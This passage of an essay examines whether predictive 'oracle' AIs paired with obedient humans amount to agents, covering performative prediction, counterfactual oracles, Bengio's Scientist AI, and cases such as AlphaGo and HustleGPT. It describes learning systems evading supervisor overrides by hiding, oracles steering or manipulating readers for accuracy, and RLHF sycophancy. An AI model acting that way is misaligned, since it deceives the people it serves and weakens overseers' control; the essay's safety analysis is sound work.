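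The test can therefore be run on an oracle in two ways. You can tell the finished model that the manager has become more obedient, as you could tell a person, and see whether its advice changes. Or you can retrain it among more obedient managers and compare the results. The two methods can give different answers. Suppose a company tries several versions of its software and sells whichever saves clinics the most hours. The version that misdescribes A saves 80 hours and the version that honestly recommends B saves 54, so the company sells the one that misdescribes A. That model may contain no estimate of anyone's obedience, and would pass the test if it were only told about the manager, even though the company's selection process followed the influence rule.

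Ryan Carey also questioned whether the definition can identify agents in practice. In a comment on *Discovering Agents* by zac_kenton (2022), the forum post that introduced the paper, he objected that somebody first has to decide what counts as a policy and what counts as a representation of its influence on the world. He asked, for example, whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant fights because it represents a desire to save its queen. He thought such questions might have no objectively right answers, and that the definition mainly showed how hard it is to identify agents. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that the reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. Everitt hoped to define "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment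 without evolving again.

Roman Leventov went further in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Discovering Agents*, arguing that the paper hadn't given a valid method for finding agents in real data. He said that testers can't directly change some of the things the method requires them to change. He also said that reflective agents, including people, can switch their whole policy after a single event, whereas the paper treats policies as fixed within each episode. Everitt conceded that nobody could run "a magical algorithm that lists all the agents in your environment", but said the point was that the experiment could be run in principle, which helps people think clearly.

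These objections are weaker in the clinic than they would be with ants, because a tester can ask the same software one question a thousand times, each time with different facts about the manager. But someone still has to choose what to measure. If a system were aiming at sales of a particular booking package, a test that counted only hours might not detect it.

### Why watching an obedient manager isn't enough

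*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) criticised the 2022 test for needing hand-labelled variables and for giving only a yes or a no. It instead measures how much better you can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always heads for it scores 0.69, the maximum with two options, and one that picks at random scores zero.

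Imagine an oracle that answers hundreds of questions about which of two plans would save more hours, where sometimes one plan is better and sometimes the other. If it always names the better plan and the manager always follows its answer, it scores 0.69 for the goal of saving hours. If nobody reads its answers, it scores zero, because a system can't score above zero for a goal it can't affect, as MacDermott and colleagues prove. The software is identical in both clinics, so by this measure the manager's obedience affects how goal-directed the oracle is. This gives some support to the actuator argument.

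It doesn't reveal the selection rule, though. When the manager always obeys, the truth rule, the plan rule and the influence rule all pick the plan that saves the most hours, and all three get the full 0.69, so we can't tell them apart by watching the pair at work. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this kind of limit in their measure, which covers only the situations a system actually meets. They suggest that changing the situation, as the 2022 test does, might separate real goals from ones that merely happen to fit. They also warn against measuring a language model against its own text, because any system that always gives the same output in the same situation can get the top score for "aiming" at what it wrote.

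### What training suggests about the rule

How developers trained a system can also show which rule it follows. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied learning systems whose supervisors sometimes override their chosen actions. Some standard training methods, including the widely used Q-learning, lead to behaviour close to the plan rule, in which the system ignores the overrides as if every action it chose took effect. Methods that just keep whatever behaviour earned the most reward take the overrides into account, and can teach a system to avoid them, for example by hiding from the supervisor or by seeming easier to interpret than it is. This behaviour is close to the influence rule and to the misdescription of plan A.

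The systems that ignore overrides also fail to learn to avoid damaging themselves, just as the planning oracle keeps recommending a reorganisation that nobody will carry out.

Mattmacdermott offered a rough scale for judging training in general. At one end he put a system that takes many actions a second and is trained over several years on a company's stock price. He thought that such a system, if competent, is almost certainly a powerful agent. At the other, safer end he put systems whose training score depends directly on their outputs rather than on what those outputs cause. He placed the reinforcement learning of current language models in between, because it rewards outcomes but over shorter periods and with less contact with the world. He admitted that an agent could still emerge by accident at the safer end, because "we don't understand enough to rule that out".

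Another commenter argued that if training at the safe end is less efficient, developers who want a certain level of ability will have to use more computing power, which might bring some of the agency back. Nobody in the exchange had data on the size of this effect.

Arbital gives reasons why an AI might not end up following the rule its designers intended. A developer could reinforce whatever behaviour earns reward without programming the system to plan. After a great deal of training, the most successful behaviour might come from internal models that forecast consequences and choose between them, and the developer couldn't easily see this. Usefulness is also a reason to build an AI that plans. An AI that only computes probabilities might manage its own thinking badly, because deciding what to think about next means choosing among options by their results. Arbital describes such a system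 as possibly "safe but useless". It presents both cases as hypothetical.

Whether this reply or the actuator argument holds for a particular system depends on the system's selection rule, and one product might follow different rules for different questions. Suppose the developers of the clinic's software checked its forecasts against what later happened but graded its advice by how satisfied managers were with it. The software would then choose its answer to "How long will people wait in March?" mainly for accuracy, and its answer to "How should we run the clinic?" partly for how the manager was likely to react.

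## Whether answers can be kept independent of their effects

Mattmacdermott's reply depends on a standard for choosing answers that stays the same whatever people do with them, and he proposed truth. Truth works well for questions about the weather, because a forecast of rain doesn't make it rain, but less well when the people a question is about will read the answer. He set those cases aside, but they are common in clinics.

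Suppose the manager asks what share of the clinic's staff will leave this year and posts the oracle's answer on the noticeboard. Staff are more likely to leave if they expect their colleagues to leave. If the forecast is above 50%, 90% of them leave, and otherwise 10% leave (the numbers are invented). Forecasts of 10% and 90% would then both come true, but a forecast of 40% would not, because only 10% would leave. An oracle that gives only true answers could therefore forecast either 10% or 90%, and the choice between them has to depend on something other than truth.

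In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. It is performatively stable if it matches what happens once people act on it, as 10% and 90% do here. They also worked out when a forecaster who keeps retraining on the latest results will settle on a stable prediction. In the clinic this takes one round, and the first forecast determines which stable prediction is reached. If the first forecast is 40%, then 10% leave, and the forecast is 10% from then on. If it is 60%, then 90% leave, and the forecast is 90% from then on, which is accurate every year even though the clinic keeps losing almost all its staff.

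Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that predictions can also defeat themselves. If the manager responded to every forecast above 50% with a pay rise that kept nearly everyone, and did nothing about the others, so that nearly everyone left, no forecast would be accurate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that such effects are more common than people think.

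Rewarding accuracy can make things worse. Suppose a forecast above 50% now drives out 98% of the staff instead of 90%. Leaving counts as 1 and staying as 0, and the oracle's penalty is the squared gap between its forecast and what each person does. The forecast of 10% has an average penalty of 0.09, and the forecast of 98% has one of about 0.02. Both are accurate, but the clinic is easier to predict when almost everyone leaves, so an oracle that minimises its penalty forecasts 98%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning from steering, and this oracle improves its score by steering. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raises the same worry about an AI that maximises its long-term accuracy, since making the world more predictable might be a good strategy.

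*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a test of whether a language model's predictions are influenced by their effects. The tester tells the model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, then asks which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. The tester then checks whether the model favours simple experiments, whose results are usually easier to predict.

The oracle's choice of words matters as well as its choice of number. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky repeated an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The oracle replies that he can't get rid of it, that he will unavoidably die soon, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction that he would die soon correct. The oracle was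 wrong only in calling his death unavoidable, because he might have lived if he hadn't read the answer.

In the example, the AI is rewarded for the accuracy of what the patient believes. Yudkowsky thought the obvious alternatives had similar faults. An AI rewarded for good outcomes might tell the patient something false because acting on it would lead to an outcome the AI scores as good. An AI rewarded for the patient's happiness would have an incentive to talk him into taking drugs. All of these rewards depend on how the patient responds to the answer, so each gives the AI a reason to choose its words for their effect on him.

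### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a "counterfactual oracle", whose score can't depend on the reader. It works as follows:

1. The manager asks a question, and the oracle produces an answer that she can't see yet.
2. Most of the time, the system shuts the oracle down with a score of zero, and only then shows her the answer.
3. Occasionally, at random, there is an "erasure". Nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and scores the oracle.

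The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a score such as −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o equals the expected value of F. The oracle earns anything other than zero only in an erasure, so its best answer is the value it expects F to have when nobody reads the answer. In that case o has no way of changing F.

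If 30% of the staff would leave without seeing any forecast, the counterfactual oracle answers 30%. When the manager posts this, the staff see a number below 50% and only 10% leave, so the forecast turns out false but does no harm. If 60% would have left anyway, the oracle answers 60%, and 90% leave after reading it. The oracle can therefore still cause more staff to leave, although it gains nothing by doing so. This lack of incentive is enough for mattmacdermott's reply, which is about why a system picks its answers, but the manager would probably want more protection.

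Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecasts, the companies' profits were 25, 24, 23, down to 0. When the public saw a company's forecast, its profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. They trained a small neural network only on forecasts that were erased unread, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on forecasts that people read stayed above zero, because a company on course for a profit of 6 makes 7.8 once people read a forecast of 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5), but the training never rewarded the network for finding that number.

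*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a causal diagram. Nothing in the actual world affects the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system plans with, so nobody has to discard real answers. It also points out that people who ask about future risks usually hope the prediction will prove false because people acted on it.

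The original design has two practical drawbacks. If one answer in every hundred is erased, the oracle learns nothing from the other ninety-nine. The manager also mustn't put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If the first oracle predicts that she will, its best answer is a forecast for a world in which she reads the second oracle's reply.

Planning questions are a bigger problem. If nobody reads a plan, nobody carries it out, and there is no result to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody still tests the treatment when the answer is erased. They can do this without seeing the answer because the question names the treatment. If the manager asks the oracle for a plan, a machine would have to carry out the hidden plan during erasures and score the oracle on the results. The oracle would then be choosing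 plans for their effects in the real clinic, with the machine as its actuator. So the design suits factual questions, but the actuator argument is mainly about planning questions.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", scores answers that people do read, but only allows answers from a short list that its designers consider safe. This should prevent a long, manipulative message, but an answer can still cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose the manager asks whether more than half of the staff will leave, and the oracle can only answer "yes" or "no". If "yes" alarms the staff as much as a forecast above 50% would, 90% leave after a "yes" and 10% leave after a "no", so either answer turns out to be right. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this the worst kind of question to ask, because the oracle would be "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it".

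### The 2025 design rules

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio and colleagues, lists several precautions against agency emerging in their Scientist AI. One is to isolate the training objective from the real world. The system trains on a fixed dataset and can improve its score only by changing its own parameters, whereas an agent trained by reward can also do so by changing its surroundings.

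Another precaution is to make sure every question has exactly one correct probability. The probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B. If B is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and any answer fits. A manager might, for example, ask how long patients would wait if the nurse both did and didn't start at eight. Bengio and colleagues worry that a hidden agent inside the system could choose its answers to such questions to influence events, so users must avoid contradictory questions. But the question about the staff has two accurate answers even though it isn't contradictory.

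For cases like that, they suggest asking counterfactual questions, such as how many people would leave if the system's answer were deleted immediately. The answer is again 30%, this time without any erasures. The harm filter then checks the answer without altering it, which could stop the 60% forecast from reaching the noticeboard. But if the manager knows that the system withholds only harmful forecasts, she can infer from a missing answer that the number was probably high.

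The deletion story also has to be consistent with the training data, or the zero-divided-by-zero problem comes back. Armstrong and O'Rourke's method has an advantage here because it actually erases some answers.

The last precaution is to give the AI no memory between questions. A hidden agent might still work out its situation from a question's wording, so Bengio and colleagues also advise leaving any mention of the AI out of the question.

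The most direct published objection to counterfactual questions comes from *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026). Once you have read the answer, the assumption that you never would is plainly false. If the outcome depends on what you believe, the answer "describes the wrong world". The manager who pins up 30% and loses 10% of her staff has seen this happen. The paper prefers to ask what will happen once somebody has read the answer, which means looking for a number p that satisfies

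P(outcome | the answer is p) = p

The paper traces this condition to work published in 1954 by Grunberg and Modigliani and by Simon. But the equation usually has several solutions, and the paper regards choosing among them as an act. It therefore turns to oracles that return a set of values. For the staff question, the set would contain 10% and 90%, and the manager would have to decide which to announce.

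The better kind of question depends on what she wants to know. If she is deciding whether to raise pay, she may well want to know how many people would leave without any announcement, but 30% is the wrong number for deciding how many temporary nurses to hire after the announcement.

### Training that ignores consequences

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, describes consequence-invariant training, in which the predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers but may not be trained on those effects. Nothing in the training objective, the rule for updating the model or the choice between saved versions may favour a predictor because of what its answers would bring about. The company in the previous section that sold whichever version saved clinics the most hours would break this rule. So would a company that kept the version with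 the smallest forecasting error after release, because a version can reduce that error by steering events toward its forecasts. Later records of what happened after the predictor's answers can enter a new dataset for another training run, but only as ordinary evidence about the world.

The paper also defines consequence invariance mathematically. The definition uses relabellings of future events that leave the past unchanged and swap only futures that were equally likely at the outset, such as swapping heads and tails for every future coin toss. Consequence-invariant training must treat a predictor and its relabelled version alike. A training process that favoured futures with more heads would not meet this definition, because after the swap it would favour futures with more tails.

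Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this condition. In their example, a position moves left and right along a line, and the relabelling is a mirror image. Pushing the position towards a point on the right breaks the symmetry, but pushing it towards the centre from both sides looks the same in the mirror, so the condition doesn't exclude it. They also say that the condition is hard to check from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relation to the plain-language rule is still an open question.

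In the clinic, the manager's software would query the predictor for the result of releasing each possible forecast. A forecast of 10% or 30% would lead 10% to leave, and a forecast of 60% or 90% would lead 90% to leave. All of these predictions can be correct at once, so the predictor does not have to choose among them. The surrounding code then finds the forecasts that match their own results, 10% and 90%, and picks one by a written rule that people have audited, such as choosing the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. If no forecast matches its own result, as in the pay-rise case, the code can pick the one that comes closest.

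A system that releases an answer of 10% because fewer people will then leave is choosing the answer for its effects. It applies the influence rule, but only to accurate answers. Although the rule is visible, the answer is true, and the predictor's answers are independent of what people do with them, the answers of the system as a whole are not.

### What the theorem bounds

Could training produce a dangerous predictor by accident, even if nothing in it rewards danger? *Safety from Honesty* proves an upper bound on the probability. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it, behind a filter that withholds risky answers, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set factor compared with a system that never answered. The bound is

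P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

To get R, sort randomly initialised predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the ideal ones, and take the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band. C is the most that training can multiply that fraction within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. (These figures are invented.)

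The proof takes only a few lines if you grant that such a C exists. It is harder to show that C and R are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but haven't measured. They argue that R is small because the harms they consider require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental health chatbot's safety filter must wrongly approve 100 risky turns for each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

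But mistakes can share a cause. A predictor that underrates every harm that builds up slowly would get all 10,000 turns wrong for the same reason. If one blind spot caused all the mistakes, the fraction would be one in a hundred. In reply to a similar worry, about a systematic misunderstanding of words, the paper argues that such a flaw would have to be rare among predictors with similar scores, and that training wouldn't favour it. This may be right, but it is the assumption in question. The paper acknowledges that nobody can directly compute either quantity in practice. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim.

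The argument that C is small depends on consequence-invariant training. If the training signal contains no information about which predictors would cause harm, only an accidental correlation could lead training towards harmful ones.

The argument makes several further assumptions:

- Nobody has chosen the training data in order to steer people.
- The text in that data carries labels, so that a web page claiming the Earth is flat enters as evidence that someone made the claim.
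- A perfectly honest predictor would itself be safe behind the filter over the whole run of answers. This could fail, because many answers that are acceptable one at a time might add up to something harmful.
- Withholding an answer is the safe default. This is reasonable for staff forecasts, but much less so for a receptionist who asks whether a patient's chest pain can wait.

Bengio and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, misuse of the predictor, questions designed to trick it, interactions between several predictors, or the safety of agents built around it. They say their guarantees don't prevent the predictor's use "as part of an agentic system". The theorem concerns only whether the predictor adds a dangerous aim of its own, so it doesn't cover a predictor paired with an obedient manager.

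### Whether a predictor can do without acting

*Safety from Honesty* also answers the objection that a competitive AI has to run experiments and look things up, which seems to require agency. The paper's reply is that the surrounding code or human staff can do this while the predictor stays as it is. The predictor can use search results, as long as nobody trains it to steer the world through its searches.

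The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* made a similar objection to the 2025 proposal. Its author argued that working out what causes what requires either taking actions or making causal assumptions, so an AI barred from seeking out information would fall behind AIs that are allowed to. A commenter answered that some useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes generally precede effects and that what people say about causes is usually right. The author replied that an AI relying on these would be indexing human knowledge rather than doing science.

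The 2025 paper had already proposed a partial solution, in which the Scientist AI suggests the experiments likely to reduce its uncertainty most, people carry them out, and the results go into its data. The predictor would then get evidence from actions without taking any. But a laboratory that ran every proposed experiment would be acting for the predictor as the obedient manager acts for the clinic's oracle. Although the proposal is a good answer for the predictor alone, it does little to show that the predictor and laboratory together are not an agent.

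The same post raised an objection that better training wouldn't remove. If someone asks how to cure cancer, the steps in the answer could include building an AI agent to do it. Neither a fixed dataset nor a lack of memory would keep that step out. The filter might exclude it if it estimated the harm correctly.

### Training on approval

Nobody has yet built the predictor that *Safety from Honesty* describes. The paper sets out requirements for labelling the data but gives no finished method. Its design doesn't start from an existing language model, and today's chatbots come from a different process.

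Developers first train chatbots to continue human text, and then commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a typical version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the chatbot's training rewards answers that the second model rates highly. The reward therefore depends on how a reader reacts, which consequence-invariant training forbids. *Safety from Honesty* attributes goals that nobody requested to both stages of training, as Bengio did in his interview. This explanation is a hypothesis, but the paper cites sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as an existing example of the problem.

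Suppose a manager tells a chatbot that she is proud of her triple-booking system and asks why her patients wait so long. The chatbot could blame the triple-booking or patients who arrive late. If slightly more raters prefer the second kind of answer, training makes the chatbot more likely to give it. Like the clinic software in the previous section, the chatbot needn't forecast her reaction for this to happen.

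Training an AI on raters' judgments is still very different from training it on how long the patients waited. Raters judge the text, so training favours answers that please a reader and doesn't reward a particular result in the clinic. Raters also prefer correct answers when they can recognise them. They are most likely to approve a false answer or reject a true one when they can't check it, and they often can't check a plan because they haven't tried it.

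## Cases in which people carried out an AI's instructions

The clinic manager is imaginary, but real people have carried out a computer's output for ten minutes, for a five-game match or for weeks. For each case we can ask who set the goal, how often the person refused or changed an instruction, and how the software chose its output. Observers at the time also commented on who deserved the credit or blame. Nobody set up these cases to test the actuator argument, so the records are incomplete, especially about refusals.

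### The man who placed AlphaGo's stones

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. The program ran on distant servers and could not place stones itself, so a DeepMind researcher, Aja Huang, sat opposite Lee. According to the British Go Association's report *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, Huang transferred the moves to and from the real board. If that means he also passed Lee's replies back to the program, he helped it observe the game as well as act in it. On the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, one spectator thought that Huang only played the moves, which was stressful enough. Another imagined him realising halfway through a game that he had misplaced a stone.

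Huang was better placed than most people to second-guess the program. He had helped to build it, and Wikipedia lists him as an amateur 6-dan, a strong player though far below Lee. The 37th move of the second game gave him a good opportunity to question its choice. A magazine scene reprinted in the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Updates* (2016) describes him taking a black stone without looking and placing it in a mostly empty part of the board, after which Lee froze. According to a commenter in *What was so great about Move 37*, the commentators first thought the move was a "misclick". They then said that they didn't understand it, that it was known to be bad, and finally that it might be good. They were at first blaming the actuator, since a misclick would have been a mistake by the person passing on the move.

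None of these accounts mentions Huang changing a move. The fifth game alone lasted 280 moves, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, so he would have placed about 140 stones. But the match required him to play AlphaGo's moves. If he had replaced move 37 with one of his own, DeepMind would have been cheating, even if his move had been better. His record is therefore a very clear example of a person acting as a reliable actuator, but poor evidence of how people treat advice they are free to reject.

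DeepMind's developers, including Huang, gave AlphaGo the goal of winning months before the match in Seoul. They trained it on human games and then, according to Google DeepMind, had it play thousands of games against versions of itself. Huang explained that neural networks let the program evaluate positions and determine its next steps (Leiden University, 2016). During a game, AlphaGo searched through possible continuations and favoured moves with a high estimated chance of winning. Its calculation included Lee's likely replies but nothing about Huang, its operator. The program had no way to use information about him, so telling it that he disliked unusual moves would have changed nothing.

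AlphaGo's selection rule is close to the plan rule, which ranks plans on the assumption that somebody will carry them out. AlphaGo had no reason to word a move persuasively or to choose one that Huang would find easier to accept. But it did choose moves for their effect on the game, and it beat Lee in four of five games. In the fourth game, which Lee won, AlphaGo had estimated a very small chance that he would play his 78th move. Once behind, it played some strange moves that lost points, seemingly to test him. A program that maximizes only its chance of winning will give up points for a small chance that its opponent makes a mistake, since losing by ten points is no worse than losing by one.

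Lee said after the second game that AlphaGo had played "a near-perfect game", and he later called the program creative. The official reports say that AlphaGo won the match and resigned the fourth game. Nobody seems to have congratulated Huang, the team member who placed AlphaGo's stones, on his play. One of the program's creators, quoted in Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, said that the team had no idea what moves it would produce and that these were "out of our hands". Since Huang placed every stone by hand, the creator clearly meant that the team did not choose the moves.

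In the record, Huang makes decisions only away from the board. According to Wikipedia, he told a university audience in the Netherlands in June 2016 that the team had fixed the weakness that appeared in the fourth game. He could change how AlphaGo chose its moves when he worked as a developer, but he couldn't, or at least wasn't supposed to, when he was its operator.

### Deep Blue and the suspicion of human help

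IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997. Members of the team that built it took turns moving its pieces and entering Kasparov's replies. As with AlphaGo, Deep Blue's builders had given it the aim of winning, and the person at the board was there to relay moves.

According to an article in the Taiwanese magazine 數理人文, a chess program such as Deep Blue looks for the move that leaves its side best off if the opponent makes the strongest reply. Suppose, with invented scores, that one move leads to a position worth +3 if the opponent replies badly and −2 if he replies well, and another leads to +1 or 0. The program picks the second move because its worst result is better. Deep Blue repeated this comparison many moves deep and, by the article's figures, examined 100 to 200 million moves a second. Murray Campbell, one of its creators,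 said in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* (2022) that the team had doubled the size of the system since losing to Kasparov in 1996 and added much more knowledge of what makes a position good or bad.

The scores came from people. Early programs used rules such as "a bishop is worth three pawns", but Deep Blue's scoring function had more than 8,000 factors. For example, a rook lost a little value if a pawn of its own colour blocked it, and less if that pawn could open the line by capturing. According to the magazine, the team's technical report says this adjustment played a decisive part in the 1997 match. So the developers supplied the goal and a great deal of detailed judgement, and the machine did the searching.

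The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* records that after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov accused IBM of cheating and demanded a rematch, which IBM declined before retiring the computer. He suspected that people had helped to choose a move, but nobody has shown that they did.

Kasparov's accusation reveals more about attribution than the praise for AlphaGo does. Everybody knew that a person was moving Deep Blue's pieces, and nobody minded. Kasparov would have had a grievance only if a person had also been choosing the moves. Both sides therefore took his opponent to be whatever chose the moves, and they counted the operator as part of the equipment as long as he didn't influence that choice.

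### HustleGPT

On 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-4, the designer Jackson Greathouse Fall volunteered for the same role, though no rules held him to it. *HustleGPT is an AI experiment in capitalism* gives the fullest wording of his prompt. Fall told GPT-4 that it was HustleGPT, "an entrepreneurial AI", and that he was its human counterpart and liaison with the physical world. It had $100, and its only goal was to turn this into as much money as possible, as quickly as possible, without breaking the law. He wrote, "I will do everything you say," and promised to keep it informed of the cash total. He also ruled out manual labour.

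Like the clinic manager's notebook, this arrangement has every part that the actuator argument requires. GPT-4 proposes a plan, Fall carries it out, and GPT-4 receives the cash total as feedback.

Fall set the goal, but the chatbot refused his first request. In *How to use AI to bootstrap* (2023), an interview published by the financial technology company Mercury, he recalled asking it to be a ruthless robot with no moral compass and no fear of the law, and said it declined to act unethically. He then decided to give it $100 and follow its instructions as closely as he could, because he wanted "to put the robot in charge and act as its servant". His account includes no instruction that he flatly refused.

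GPT-4 suggested a website about eco-friendly products that would earn commission on sales. It named the business Green Gadget Guru, wrote a prompt for an image generator to make the logo, and gave Fall instructions for designing the site and for spending $40 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Fall (2023) reported in his own thread that the first web address GPT-4 suggested was over budget, so they settled on another. Because the price forced this change, it doesn't show whether Fall would have refused an affordable instruction that he thought was bad.

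Fall also passed other people's proposals to GPT-4. When strangers offered to invest, he had it accept, decline or negotiate. One of them bought 4% of the revenue for $100. The business raised $1,378.84 in one day, and Fall then took no more funding. When CNN asked for an interview, he asked GPT-4 what to say, and it suggested using the airtime to hire a web designer and a writer.

About a month in, Green Gadget Guru had made $130, mostly from promoted tweets about the project and none of it from sales. Futurism later reported that the business hadn't worked out. The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT* describes how the project went viral and then drew a backlash, after Fall had promised daily updates for 30 days.

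The money that did arrive is hard to credit to GPT-4's plan. Judged by income, Fall, who carried out the plan, contributed more than GPT-4 did. Fortune (2023) put his following at fewer than 4,000 before the experiment and more than 96,000 within days. People were following the story of a man who obeyed an AI, and some of them paid to be part of it. Fall had thought of that story and told it himself. He also started a community for people experimenting with AI, an idea he had without the chatbot's help.

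Fall's goal determined little of what he did, however. He asked GPT-4 to make money, and he ended up promoting sustainable gadgets because it had picked them. He credited it with ideas he would never have had, such as peer-to-peer lending. He also thought his biggest contribution was asking it to run the project at all, and said that knowing which basic questions to ask about a new business had been valuable.

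How GPT-4 picked its suggestions is the least documented part. It was a language model, and the prompt gave it the role of an entrepreneurial AI with $100, so it may have written what such an AI would presumably say. Training on people's ratings may also have pushed it towards plans that sounded good to a reader. Either explanation would account for the commission website, which is common advice for making money online. Fall doesn't seem to have checked whether the suggestions changed with his willingness to follow them.

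Journalists described Fall's role inconsistently, sometimes within a few sentences. Boing Boing (2023) called HustleGPT his "entrepreneurial AI boss" and Fall its human liaison. TweakTown's *ChatGPT is instructing a man on how to run a business* described him as "an instrument" of the chatbot's instructions, which is nearly the wording of the actuator argument. The Hustle called the chatbot an "AI business partner". Futurism put quotation marks round "run" when it wrote that ChatGPT ran the business, and called Fall ChatGPT's right-hand man. The sceptical wording came after the business, Green Gadget Guru, had failed. If it had been profitable, journalists might have kept calling the chatbot the boss.

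### Speaking a chatbot's words aloud

Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie, psychologists at the London School of Economics, created an arrangement that gave the person even less to decide. The person, whom they called an echoborg, speaks words that a computer program has chosen. In a university blog post, Heasman and Corti (2015) explain that one aim was to see how a real human body would affect the way people perceive a machine's side of the conversation.

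In the late 1970s Stanley Milgram, the psychologist famous for his experiments on obedience, had people repeat whatever someone in another room said to them through a hidden earpiece. He once supplied the words for 11- and 12-year-old children while teachers interviewed them, and none of the teachers noticed. In *A truly human interface* (2015), Corti and Gillespie adapted this method by replacing the hidden speaker with a chatbot, usually Cleverbot.

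In the version closest to ordinary conversation, it worked like this:

1. A participant talks to a stranger sitting about six feet away.
2. A researcher in the next room listens through a concealed microphone and types the participant's words into the chatbot, shortening long speeches.
3. The researcher reads the chatbot's reply into a microphone.
4. The stranger, a trained graduate student, hears the reply in her ear and repeats it aloud.

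The delay averaged roughly four to six seconds. Repeating speech takes little effort with practice, so the student could match her gestures to the words, for instance by shaking her head on a "no". The chatbot had no control over her face or posture.

The first experiment was a version of the Turing test in which 41 interrogators each questioned a chatbot and a person and had to say which was which. All 21 interrogators who read the replies as text answered correctly, as did 18 of the 20 who heard two students speak the replies and knew that the words weren't the students' own. The human voice raised the chatbot's average rating for seeming human from 2.14 to 4.05 out of 10, still below the real person's 8.15.

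In the second experiment, 58 participants learned that they would talk to someone who was either passing on a chatbot's words or only imitating a chatbot. In every case, a student passed on a chatbot's words. Of the 30 participants who read the replies on a screen, 11 thought a person was making them up, as did 22 of the 28 who sat opposite the student.

In the third experiment, the researchers didn't mention chatbots, and participants thought they were meeting another volunteer. Fourteen of the 21 who read the replies on a screen said afterwards that they felt they had spoken to a computer, compared with 3 of the 20 who met the student. Fifteen of those 20 suspected that she was acting or giving scripted answers. Some guessed that the study was about shyness, or about talking to someone with a disability. Those who met her were also less comfortable than those who read a screen (3.44 against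 5.52 out of 10).

The samples were small and the chatbots were poor by today's standards, so the percentages may not carry over to current systems. The design is more useful here than the numbers. The students repeated what they heard, and Corti and Gillespie report no case of one refusing or improving a line. However, because Cleverbot had no consistent identity, the researchers overrode it whenever a participant asked for its name, occupation or home, substituting stock replies that presented it as a psychology student from London named Kim.

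The person speaking Cleverbot's replies carried out its output almost perfectly, yet it would be strange to say that this created an agent. Cleverbot produced replies by drawing on its past conversations with people online. Going by that description, it didn't predict how a reply would affect the listener or compare possible results. Only the researchers had a goal, which was to see how participants reacted. In Milgram's version, the person repeating the words could be just as obedient, but the words came from a hidden person who was trying to get a child through an interview.

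The participants' mistakes also show the risk of relying on appearances. People who hadn't been told otherwise mostly attributed the words to the person who spoke them. In Seoul, everybody knew about AlphaGo and attributed the moves to it, although Huang placed the stones.

Corti and Gillespie also imagined a bot that sent words to one of the speaker's ears and commands such as "smile" or "stand up" to the other. They wrote that this would give the bot "greater agency" over the echoborg's behaviour. It would certainly let the bot control more of the speaker's body. Whether it would give the bot more agency, in the sense of choosing actions by their results, depends on how the bot picks commands such as "smile".

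### A shop with an AI manager

In Anthropic's Project Vend, an AI made requests of people. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They told it to make a profit by stocking products that people wanted, and to avoid going bankrupt. It could search the web, keep notes, message customers and change the prices at the checkout. It could also ask Andon Labs' staff, who charged by the hour, to restock the shelves.

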